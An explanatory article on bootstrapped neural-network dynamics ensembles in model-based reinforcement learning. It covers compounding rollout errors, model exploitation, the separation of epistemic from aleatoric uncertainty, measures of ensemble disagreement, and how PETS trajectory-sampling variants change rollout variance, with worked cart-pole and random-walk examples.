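# Bootstrapped dynamics ensembles in model-based reinforcement learning: rollout variance and epistemic uncertainty

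## What is an imagined rollout, and how do its errors mislead an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and practises in that model as well as in the real environment. A dynamics ensemble is a set of these models, usually neural networks, trained separately on resampled versions of the same data. When their predictions agree, the data were probably sufficient to determine the answer, and disagreement suggests that they were not. Researchers dispute how reliable this signal is, but some such signal is needed because of the way a single model fails.

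### A cart, a pole and the basic terms

The task is to swing up a pendulum hinged to a cart and balance it upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) simulates this problem with a half-kilogram cart and a half-metre pendulum. The state is all the information the model needs about the present moment. Here it consists of four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The action is a horizontal force between −10 and 10 newtons, which the controller can change every 100 milliseconds. Each state has a cost, from 0 when the pendulum's tip is at its target to almost 1 when the tip is far away. One minus that cost serves as a reward.

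A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its quality is its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, which is one second on the cart, and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

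Many algorithms also learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training moves this estimate towards a value target. The simplest target is r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next state s′. Suppose the current estimate for a push to the left is 4.0, the push earns a reward of 0.2, and the Q-value at the next state is 5.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.7, so training raises the estimate from 4.0 towards 4.7. If s′ comes from a model and is wrong, the target is calculated from the wrong state.

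### What a learned model saves

A model-free algorithm learns its policy and Q-function from real experience alone, and collecting that experience on a physical machine is slow and can cause damage. A dynamics model lets the agent reuse the experience. After fitting the model to recorded transitions, the agent picks a starting state, chooses an action with its policy, uses the model to predict the next state, and repeats from there. The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout. On the simulated cart, 2.5 seconds of imagined motion takes 25 model calls and doesn't require pushing the cart itself.

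Learning a dynamics model can greatly reduce the real interaction an agent needs. Deisenroth and colleagues' algorithm, PILCO, learned to swing up a physical cart-pole from a total of 17.5 seconds of interaction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which plans with an ensemble of neural networks. On a simulated running robot known as the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small unicycle robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

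Frauenknecht and colleagues sort the uses of a model into four groups. Planning methods try many action sequences in the model, carry out the first action of the best one, and plan again from the resulting state. Dyna-style methods, such as MBPO, fill a dataset with imagined transitions and train a model-free learner on it. Value expansion replaces the simple value target with a longer one, such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, a₃), in which the model supplies the intermediate steps. The fourth group, which includes PILCO, differentiates the predicted return through the whole rollout and adjusts the policy along the gradient.

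### How a small error grows

All four uses feed predictions back into the model. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) write the resulting error as a recursion in which the first prediction contains an error ε₁, the second step takes that faulty state as input and adds ε₂, and so on to the end of the rollout.

How much a model's errors grow during a rollout depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies deviations. Suppose a system has one state variable and multiplies any deviation by ρ at each step, and the model is exactly right except for an error of 0.01 per step. After 25 steps the accumulated error is 0.01 × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ²⁴), which is about 0.02 for ρ = 0.5, 0.25 for ρ = 1, and 4.7 for ρ = 1.2. A hanging pendulum with friction resembles the first case because it settles after any starting push, while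 a pendulum balanced upright resembles the last because a slight lean grows.

Lambert and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They built linear systems with three state variables, set the growth factor by hand, and trained one-step models on each. The error soon levelled off in the stable systems but diverged too fast to plot in the unstable ones. Extra noise raised the error without making it diverge faster, and extra state dimensions had little effect if the system's stability stayed the same. On several simulated robots the error also levelled off eventually, but mostly at a point where the predictions were already useless for control.

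Errors also grow because the network was trained only on real states, but after a few steps its input may be a state that cannot occur. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) treats these "fake" inputs as a main reason one-step models fail, and proposes predicting the outcome of a whole action sequence at once.

Theory is kinder to models than this record suggests. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a standard result, the simulation lemma:

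|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × (average one-step error)

Here J is the expected return of policy π and V_max is the largest possible return. The one-step error is the distance between the true and predicted distributions over next states, averaged over the states the policy actually visits. The error in the predicted return, as a fraction of V_max, grows only in proportion to the horizon, and Jiang points out that almost all model-free methods do no better.

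Jiang attributes the bad reputation to practitioners minimising the wrong error. Most train a network to make a point prediction close to the observed next state. A point prediction one millimetre off puts all its probability on a state that never happens, so under the lemma it is as wrong as a prediction one metre off. A one-millimetre error is harmless only where the value of a state changes smoothly with the state, as it does on much of the cart's track but not near the angle beyond which no permitted force can keep the pendulum from falling.

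### How optimisation finds the errors

Model errors do more than add noise, because the agent chooses the policy or action sequence with the highest predicted return, which favours overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 force sequences, each truly worth a return of 5, and the model's estimates scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.2, but the sequence the planner picks will return only 5. Training a policy with many gradient steps inside the model searches for high predicted returns far more thoroughly.

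Researchers call the result model exploitation, meaning that the policy scores well in the model by using the model's errors. For example, a model with little data about the cart's pendulum in the upright position might wrongly predict that it stays up by itself. A policy trained on that prediction would swing the pendulum up, stop pushing, and collect a reward near 1 at every imagined step, while the real pendulum fell. Frauenknecht and colleagues express the gap between model and real returns as an inequality, in which the real return is at least the model's return minus some quantity C. Most ensemble methods are designed to keep C small.

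*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, with finite sets of states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable on any reasonably rich set of policies, unless it preserves the whole ranking or ranks all policies equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

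The theorem alone is less alarming than it sounds, since a reversed ranking may involve a trivial difference in return. The same researchers therefore ask how long the effective horizon can be before reversals larger than ε become possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by at most δ in any state, the answer is

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

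For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives 11 steps. With a horizon of 100 steps, the same model allows reversals of up to about 50, half of the largest possible return. These are worst cases, and real models may do much better, but they show why so many algorithms keep rollouts short.

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether long imagined rollouts mislead an agent. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator, where long rollouts from the start of a task can end in successes that the real robot would not achieve. It therefore starts some rollouts from recorded moments close to the critical step. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner that replans at every step over a short horizon, showed only small differences between predicted and actual return on a simulated two-link pendulum. In a November 2026 test, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent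 World Models* (2026) found that longer imagined rollouts gave better robot policies throughout the range tried, possibly because they more often reached a state that counted as success. The harm from a long rollout depends on how accurate the model is in the states the rollout visits, as well as on its length.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent has to separate two sources of uncertainty in its predictions to know which states to avoid. One is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the environment. The simulated cart-pole that Lambert and colleagues used adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every state variable, so the same push from the same state leads to slightly different results each time. Even a perfect model trained on unlimited data would have to predict a range of outcomes.

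Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. Random pushes at the start of learning leave the pendulum swinging near the bottom, so the dataset contains almost nothing about the upright position. Many different functions fit the recorded swings equally well but predict different motion at the top. The physics there is no more random than at the bottom, and data from the top would resolve the disagreement.

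Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data removes, but the data must be informative about what is unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes this qualification precise with an example in which all the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip, while the label in a second region equals a hidden bit. One observation from the second region reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first gives any information about it. Similarly, another hour of data from a hanging pendulum is poor evidence about balancing. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty itself contradictory, though work on dynamics ensembles still relies on it.

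A single network can learn how much the next state varies at random. Chua and colleagues train a network to output a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next state. For one state variable, the loss is (μ − s′)²/Σ + log Σ. The first term penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the second keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when Σ matches the actual scatter of next states around the prediction. But the loss is computed only on recorded transitions, so nothing constrains Σ away from them, and Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values there. Training also produces only one set of weights, so the output gives no information about other functions that would have fit the data equally well.

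A network could also be trained to output its own epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) uses a coin example to show why a common way of doing this fails. A learner sees some tosses and must output a distribution over the coin's probability of heads, which should be wide after few tosses and narrow after many. If training minimises the average loss over that distribution, the best output is complete certainty that the probability is 0.75, whether the learner has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses or 3,000 in 4,000. This happens because, with the usual convex losses, a spread-out distribution never has a lower average loss than a single prediction at its mean. A penalty that pulls the output towards a prior distribution prevents this collapse, but the resulting uncertainty then depends partly on the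 prior. The paper's proofs concern classifiers, but the same difficulty applies to dynamics models, because the training data contain outcomes and never the correct amount of uncertainty.

Gaussian processes, the standard choice before neural ensembles, avoid the problem by keeping a probability distribution over all the functions that could have produced the data, so their variance grows away from the data. When Deisenroth and colleagues carried this variance through the rollout, PILCO's average success on the simulated cart-pole was 94.52%, compared with 0% when they kept only the mean function. The computation for each predicted step grew with the square of the number of data points, so they switched to an approximation after 300 points. Chua and colleagues add that the usual smoothness assumptions suit robots badly once they make contact with objects.

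## How is a bootstrapped ensemble built, and what does its disagreement measure?

A dynamics ensemble replaces the Gaussian process's distribution over functions with a few functions, usually five neural networks that all fit the recorded transitions but may differ elsewhere. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) still follows the 2018 PETS recipe and credits the bootstrap with capturing epistemic uncertainty. This probably overstates the bootstrap's role, since most of the disagreement between neural networks seems to come from their random starting weights.

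### One member

For the cart and pole, a PETS network takes six numbers as input: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angular velocity, the sine and cosine of its angle, and the force. The sine and cosine replace the raw angle because 0 and 2π radians put the pole in the same position. The network has eight outputs, a mean and a variance for each of the four state variables.

The network predicts the change in the state, which is added to the current state to get the next one. Suppose the cart is 0.50 metres from the centre and moving away from it at 0.2 metres per second. After 100 milliseconds it is at about 0.52 metres, so the network's target is 0.02 metres. A network that predicted the position would first have to learn to copy 0.50 from input to output. Adding the current state does not change the predicted variance, because the current state is a known number.

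The loss for one state variable, (μ − s′)²/Σ + log Σ, is, apart from a constant, twice the negative logarithm of the Gaussian probability density that the network assigned to the value that occurred. If that value is 0.1 away from the predicted mean, a predicted variance of 0.01 gives a loss of 1 + log 0.01 = −3.6. A variance of 1 gives a loss of 0.01, and an overconfident variance of 0.0001 gives 90.8. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, or the average squared error when there are many transitions from similar states. PETS adds up this loss over all state variables and all recorded transitions.

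An ensemble can also be built without a variance output, by training each network only to minimise squared error and using the spread between their predictions as the uncertainty estimate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tried this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and got worse uncertainty estimates than with a learned variance. Chua and colleagues found a similar pattern in control tasks, where ensembles with a variance output performed best on every task except cart-pole. A single network with a variance output performed slightly better than an ensemble without one.

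A Gaussian output has only one peak. If a robot's foot either catches on a ledge or slips past it, the next states form two clusters, and the network's predicted mean falls between them, where the foot never lands.

### Bounds on the predicted variance

Away from the data, where the loss leaves the predicted variance unconstrained, Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode. They fixed this by forcing the logarithm of the variance, ℓ, to stay between a lower and an upper bound in two steps:

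ℓ′ = ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ)

ℓ″ = ℓ_min + softplus(ℓ′ − ℓ_min)

The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. With bounds of −10 and 0 on the log variance, an output of −5 passes through almost unchanged, giving a variance of 0.0067. An output of 5 would give a variance of 148, but the bounds reduce it to 0.99. An output of −20 would give a variance of two billionths, but the bounds raise it to 0.000045. A small penalty during training keeps the bounds from drifting beyond the largest and smallest variances found on the training data.

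The bounds rule out extreme values, but away from the training data the predicted variance is still arbitrary within them. PETS trains several networks to give the planner another signal there.

### Resampling the data

PETS trains each of its five ensemble members on N transitions drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of N transitions. Some transitions appear several times in a resample and others not at all. The chance that a given transition is missing from a resample is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. Each resample therefore contains about 63% of the dataset's transitions. If the dataset has 1,000 transitions, each member trains on about 632 of them. About 100 transitions appear in all five resamples, and about 7 appear in none.

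Ideally, a researcher would collect five separate datasets from the robot, train a model on each, and see how much the models differ. That would be too expensive, so the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, imitates the experiment by drawing new datasets from the existing one.

Chua and colleagues illustrated the result with 2,000 points from a noisy sine curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two bootstrapped networks made nearly the same predictions near the points, but their predictions diverged in the gap.

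### What averaging removes

A simple example shows how bootstrapping affects the variance of each member and the correlation between members. Suppose a model predicts how much a particular push changes the cart's velocity by averaging the changes from N recorded pushes, whose noise has variance σ². This average has a variance of σ²/N around the true value. The average of a bootstrap resample varies around the full average with a further variance of about σ²/N, so each member's total variance is about 2σ²/N. Half of this variance comes from the recorded data, which all members share, so the correlation between any two members is about 0.5.

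For B predictors that each have variance s² and correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/B

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) proves the formula by expanding the variance of the sum of B predictions. This variance contains B variances, each equal to s², and B(B − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs². Dividing the total by B² and rearranging gives the formula. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.5s² + 0.1s² = 0.6s². Ten members would reduce it to 0.55s², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5s². *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) identifies this floor, ρs², as the reason random forests, which average many decision trees, are designed to make their trees different.

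In the cart example s² is 2σ²/N, so the average of five bootstrapped members has a variance of 1.2σ²/N, which is 20% higher than the variance of the plain average of all the data. The variance among the members is (1 − ρ)s² on average, or σ²/N, which equals the variance of the plain average. If each member used the full dataset, all five would output the same number, so in this example their disagreement comes entirely from the bootstrap.

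### Bootstrap or random starting weights?

Two neural networks trained on identical data can also end up as different functions, because their loss has many minima and the networks can start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this variation to build *deep ensembles*, which have five members by default, each trained on the full dataset. They found that random starting weights and shuffling were enough for good performance, and that bootstrapping made performance worse.

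Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, had already measured how bootstrapping reduces accuracy in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a single network was right 77.1% of the time. Averaging four networks with different starting weights raised that to 80.7%, whereas four bootstrapped networks with the same starting weights reached only 78.4%. Combining bootstrapping with different starting weights gave 79.0%. On the much larger ImageNet, one architecture did worse with five bootstrapped networks (55.0%) than with a single network trained on all the data (58.9%).

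A resample repeats some images and omits others, and either could lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with resampling, so the missing images cause the drop. In the averaging formula, resampling can lower the correlation ρ, but it raises each member's variance s² by more than enough to cancel the gain.

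Later work has not shown bootstrapping to be better in this respect. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for the share of distinct points and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. Bootstrapped ensembles also did worse in every experiment in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024).

Dynamics ensembles are also used to estimate uncertainty, not only to predict accurately. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, point out that members trained on the same data share an error caused by the particular noise in those data. This error moves all the members in the same direction, so averaging cannot reduce it and disagreement cannot reveal it. Their method leaves the original ensemble and its accuracy unchanged. They save a copy of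 each network late in training, replace the targets with new ones drawn from that network's own predicted distribution, and repeat the last stretch of training from the saved copy. The distance between the original and the retrained network estimates the shared error. Because retraining starts late, the network is likely to settle in the same minimum, so the change reflects the new targets rather than a new random start. Adding this estimate gave significantly better confidence intervals than an ordinary deep ensemble.

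Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty a plain ensemble misses. For most tasks, they made ten resampled versions of a dataset and trained ten networks on each, which let them separate the uncertainty due to resampling from the uncertainty due to random training. Across four classification tasks, the uncertainty due to resampling was between 0.21 and 0.55 times that due to random training. A plain ensemble captures only the uncertainty due to random training, so it would miss roughly a sixth to a third of the total. The missed share was largest for a medical dataset of 900 images but almost as large for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million, so the experiment doesn't establish whether resampling matters more when data are scarce, as they are early in robot learning.

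Jain and Bates also kept every example and gave each one a random weight in the loss. The same technique would work for a dynamics model, whose loss is also a sum over examples.

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) note that random starting weights alone don't produce disagreement in linear regression. The loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches the same answer however little data there is. They proved that perturbing the targets with noise of the right size and pulling each member towards a different random prior guess recovers the correct Bayesian uncertainty in that setting. Resampling helped when the signal-to-noise ratio differed greatly between inputs, but offered no significant benefit when the ratio was uniform and the priors were well tuned. They also object that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on problems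 with little noise, and scored each prediction separately. An imagined rollout chains many predictions together, so the relationship between errors at different states also matters.

This suggests that resampling adds little beyond what random starting weights already provide on the simulated robots used to test most dynamics ensembles, where the physics is nearly deterministic. Resampling is more likely to help on physical robots whose noise depends on the state, such as one whose leg moves predictably in the air and erratically on gravel.

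### Splitting the variance of one prediction

Once the members are trained, the usual way to combine them is to treat each as equally likely to be right. The variance of the combined prediction then has two parts, the mean of the members' variances and the variance of their means:

total variance = (1/B) Σ σᵢ² + (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Here μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance that member i predicts, and μ̄ is the average of the means. Suppose five members predict that a push will change the pendulum's angular velocity by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 radians per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the variances is 0.01. The means average 1.0, and their variance is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² + 0.2²)/5 = 0.02. The total variance is 0.03, of which two thirds is disagreement.

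Researchers usually interpret the noise of 0.01 as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement of 0.02 as epistemic uncertainty. If more data brought the five means to between 0.98 and 1.02, the disagreement would fall to 0.0002 and the noise would stay at 0.01. This interpretation works well only near the training data, since the predicted noise may be arbitrary elsewhere.

A subtler failure can occur where there is plenty of data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that errors shared by all the members are counted as noise in the environment instead of model uncertainty. Suppose the true change in angular velocity is 1.5 on average, but the settings that prevent overfitting keep every network's prediction close to 1.0. The variance that minimises the loss is then the real noise plus the squared error, 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Disagreement remains 0.02, so the ensemble predicts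 a noisy environment with little model uncertainty, although the environment is predictable and the model is wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues showed this on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and slowly on the right, with a lot of noise. A deep ensemble failed to learn the quick oscillations, and in that region it predicted far too much noise while its members disagreed little.

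Users of dynamics ensembles usually assume this problem does not arise. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement as a proxy for model error, assuming that each network has enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. Jiménez and colleagues accept that large networks can represent almost any function, but argue that finite data and regularisation still bias what the networks learn, and that comparing members cannot reveal a bias they all share.

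### Turning disagreement into a number

The variance of the means is only one way to measure disagreement. The table shows five measures for the example above and for the same five means with each predicted standard deviation doubled to 0.2. The divergences in the last two rows measure the difference between whole probability distributions, and are zero when the distributions are identical.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
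|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | average of (μᵢ − μ̄)² | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest pairwise distance | largest distance between any μᵢ and μⱼ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest distance from the mean | largest distance between any μᵢ and μ̄ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Divergence from the mixture | average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member from the combined distribution | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise divergence | average geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs | 0.63 | 0.16 |

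The three measures based on means ignore the predicted noise. The divergences in effect divide the gap between two means by that noise, so the same gap gives a larger divergence when both members predict low variance. This is sensible if the predicted variances are accurate, but they are unreliable away from the data.

In theory, the natural choice is the members' average divergence from their mixture. It equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members, the same quantity that Jain and Bates estimated for classifiers. But it has no closed formula for Gaussian members, and approximating it by sampling is too slow for an algorithm that checks every imagined transition. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2024) therefore compare members in pairs. For each pair, they construct an intermediate Gaussian, which lies closer to the member with the smaller variance, and average the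 two members' divergences from it. This average has an exact formula, and five members require only ten comparisons.

Ensemble size also affects the largest pairwise distance between the members' means much more than it affects their variance. If the means are normally distributed, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.1 with ten, so a cut-off tuned on this distance with five members will be too strict for ten. When the state has several variables, any distance also combines metres, radians and velocities, so its value depends on how the variables are scaled.

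Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, listed the measures that existing algorithms use. MOReL, an offline method, uses the largest pairwise distance. Another method samples a next state from one member and takes the variance of the log-probabilities that all members assign to it. A third calculates the divergence between one randomly chosen member and the rest combined. Lu and colleagues favour the square root of the total variance, which includes the predicted noise, and found it statistically very similar to the largest pairwise distance.

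Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measure the spread around a weighted mean, in which members that predict less noise count for more. If the member that predicted 1.2 in the example had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the weighted mean would move from 1.0 to 1.075, and the spread around it would rise from 0.02 to about 0.026. The more confident member gets more weight whether or not its confidence is justified.

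MOPO, another offline method, bases its penalty on the largest noise that any member predicts and does not compare the members' means. If the five means in the example were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the same standard deviations, MOPO's penalty would be the same.

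## What happens to variance when an ensemble is rolled forward?

The measures of disagreement described so far apply to a single prediction. A rollout chains many predictions together, and each of the five ensemble members predicts its own next state, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. PETS uses the prediction of a randomly chosen member. In a simple random walk, two versions of this rule give variances that differ by a factor of seven after ten steps.

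### How PETS chooses an action

PETS plans with model predictive control and has no policy network. At every real step, it searches for a new action sequence and carries out only the first action. On the cart, a sequence might contain 25 forces covering 2.5 seconds. Replanning limits the damage from model errors because every imagined rollout starts from a freshly measured state.

The search uses the cross-entropy method, which improves a probability distribution over action sequences in several rounds. The distribution is usually a Gaussian that treats the actions as independent, as in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021). Suppose the first round draws 500 sequences of forces with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 newtons. The planner scores them in the model and keeps the best 50, whose first forces average −6 newtons with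 a standard deviation of 2. It then fits a new Gaussian to those 50 and draws the next 500 sequences from it, so the second round concentrates on pushes to the left.

Random shooting, the alternative to the cross-entropy method, draws all the action sequences at once from a fixed distribution and takes the best. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on the half-cheetah, using the simulator in place of a learned model so that model errors could not affect the result. Each method could try 2,500 sequences per decision. The cross-entropy method divided them into five rounds of 500 and earned significantly more reward.

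This kind of planning saves real interaction but requires a lot of computation. With 2,500 sequences, 20 simulated copies of the state per sequence and a horizon of 25 steps, choosing one real action requires 1.25 million predictions, which a robot often has to make in less than 50 milliseconds.

PETS first trains the ensemble on transitions from one trial of random actions. It then runs the planner for a whole trial, adds the new transitions to the dataset, and retrains the ensemble before the next trial. The dynamics model doesn't depend on the reward, so in principle it can be reused for a new task in the same environment. Chua and colleagues also tried to train a policy by differentiating through the ensemble, but their initial experiments did not produce an effective algorithm.

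### Moving 20 particles through five members

To score an action sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one a member of the ensemble. At each step, that member takes the particle's state and the step's action and outputs a Gaussian, from which PETS draws the particle's next state. The score is the particles' average reward at each step, summed over the steps. The particles drift apart because each draw is random and because different members make different predictions.

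Chua and colleagues call this procedure trajectory sampling and tested two versions. In TS1, each particle draws a new member at every step, while in TS-infinity it keeps the same member for the whole rollout. The argument for TS-infinity is that the laws of physics don't change during a trial. Each member is one guess about those laws, so a TS-infinity particle shows what would happen if that guess were correct, whereas a TS1 particle moves under laws that may change at every step.

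With TS-infinity, the planner can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any point in the rollout, as in the one-step decomposition. The average variance among particles that share a member estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance between the members' average positions estimates the epistemic part. Each TS1 particle has followed a mixture of members, so the planner can't group them by member.

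The experiments included three other ways of moving the state forward:

- Mean propagation uses a single particle and moves it to the ensemble's average prediction at each step, ignoring all uncertainty.
- Moment matching pools the predictions for all particles and members, fits one Gaussian to them, and draws a fresh set of particles from it at every step.
- Distribution sampling fits a Gaussian for each particle separately, using the five members' predictions for that particle, and draws the particle's next state from it.

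Moment matching can put particles in states that none of them would otherwise reach. Suppose the pendulum is almost upright, and half the particles fall to the left and half to the right. A Gaussian fitted to both groups peaks in the middle, so many of the new particles start the next step upright and collect a high reward. Distribution sampling is less drastic because it smooths over the members' differences without merging particles that have already separated. Chua and colleagues included moment matching because earlier work had found that it sometimes helps an agent learn from less data, for unclear reasons.

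### A ten-step random walk

At each step, a point on a line moves by a fixed drift plus random noise with variance 0.01. Five ensemble members estimate the drift as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and all predict the noise correctly. These are the same numbers as in the one-step example, where the variance of the means was 0.02.

After ten steps, the true process has a variance of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, all from noise. Under TS1, each step adds the noise and a fresh random choice of drift, so the variance is 10 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.3. Under TS-infinity, each particle keeps the same drift throughout, so a particle with a drift of 1.2 moves 0.2 further than average at every step. The members' mean final positions are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which have a variance of 2.0, and adding the noise gives 2.1.

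With T steps, noise variance v and disagreement d, the three variances are:

true process: Tv

TS1: Tv + Td

TS-infinity: Tv + T²d

The variance due to disagreement between members grows in proportion to the number of steps under TS1, which redraws the member at every step, and to the square of that number under TS-infinity, which keeps the same member throughout. Under TS1 the members' errors partly cancel, since a particle that draws a high drift at one step will probably draw a lower one soon afterwards, whereas a fixed member repeats its error. If each step added noise with variance 0.01 and the drift varied between members with variance 0.02, the variance after 25 steps would be 0.25 from noise alone, 0.75 under TS1 and 12.75 under TS-infinity.

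| Method | Variance after ten steps |
|---|---|
| True process | 0.1 |
| Mean propagation | 0 |
| Moment matching | 0.3 |
| Distribution sampling | 0.3 |
| TS1 | 0.3 |
| TS-infinity | 2.1 |

Moment matching and distribution sampling agree with TS1 here because they also mix the members' predictions at every step. The methods differ in the shape of the distribution, which matters more when the dynamics are nonlinear.

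Suppose the true drift is 1.2. The point then ends near 12, while every method predicts 10 on average, so the error is 2.0. Under TS1 the standard deviation is √0.3 = 0.55, which makes the error 3.7 standard deviations, and fewer than one particle in 5,000 would end that far out. Under TS-infinity the standard deviation is 1.45, which makes the error 1.4 standard deviations. One particle in ten ends at 12 or beyond, or two of the 20 that PETS uses.

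If the true drift is 1.0, the average prediction is right and both distributions are too wide. TS1 overstates the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7 and TS-infinity by a factor of 4.6. But the true drift is unknown during planning. If each of the five drifts is equally likely to be the true one, the squared distance between the predicted average and the actual final position averages 2.1, which equals the variance under TS-infinity. TS1 would be correct if the drift changed at random at every step.

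TS-infinity covers an error only if at least one member's predictions reveal it. If the true drift were 1.4, the point would end near 14, and even the highest group of particles would be more than six of its own standard deviations away.

The gap between the two versions is probably smaller on a real robot. In the random walk, a member's error is the same everywhere, but a neural network that predicts too much acceleration in one state may predict too little in another. If a member's errors at successive states were unrelated, they would cancel under TS-infinity as well, and the variance would fall to that of TS1. Neighbouring states usually produce similar errors, so over a short rollout the gap is probably smaller than in the random walk but not zero.

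### Is the extra spread a fault?

Most recent algorithms redraw the ensemble member at every step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this approach for overestimating the total variance. Their main illustration is also a simple one-dimensional process, in which rollouts from a trained ensemble spread out much faster than the real trajectories, until the imagined states were unfit for training a policy. They propose a rollout method, Infoprop, that removes the excess variance.

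On this view, 0.1 is right for the random walk and TS1's 0.3 is already too much. That is reasonable if the purpose is to produce imagined transitions that resemble real ones. The argument assumes that the ensemble's average is close to the truth. Frauenknecht and colleagues state this assumption and try to satisfy it by using the model only where its uncertainty is low. If the true drift is 1.2, a narrow distribution around 10 misses the true outcome, and a planner that must allow for this possibility needs the wider distribution.

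*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between the two versions. Redrawing the member at every step is equivalent to acting in one blended environment, whose next state comes from the mixture of all the members' predictions. Keeping one member per episode gives the average of the returns in five separate environments. Redrawing is mathematically convenient because what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can learn an ordinary Q-function for the blended environment. With a fixed member, it also depends on which member the particle is following. Lin and colleagues redraw the member for every transition in their own algorithm, but warn that independent draws can't generally replace a fixed member, because they lose the dependence between one step and the next.

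### From particles to an estimated return

Trajectory sampling widens the distribution of imagined states, but the planner averages reward over the particles, and averaging over members makes the estimated return less variable. Suppose the reward at each step of the random walk is the change in position, with no discounting, so the return is the final position. The members' estimates of the return are then 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the planner's score is their mean, 10.

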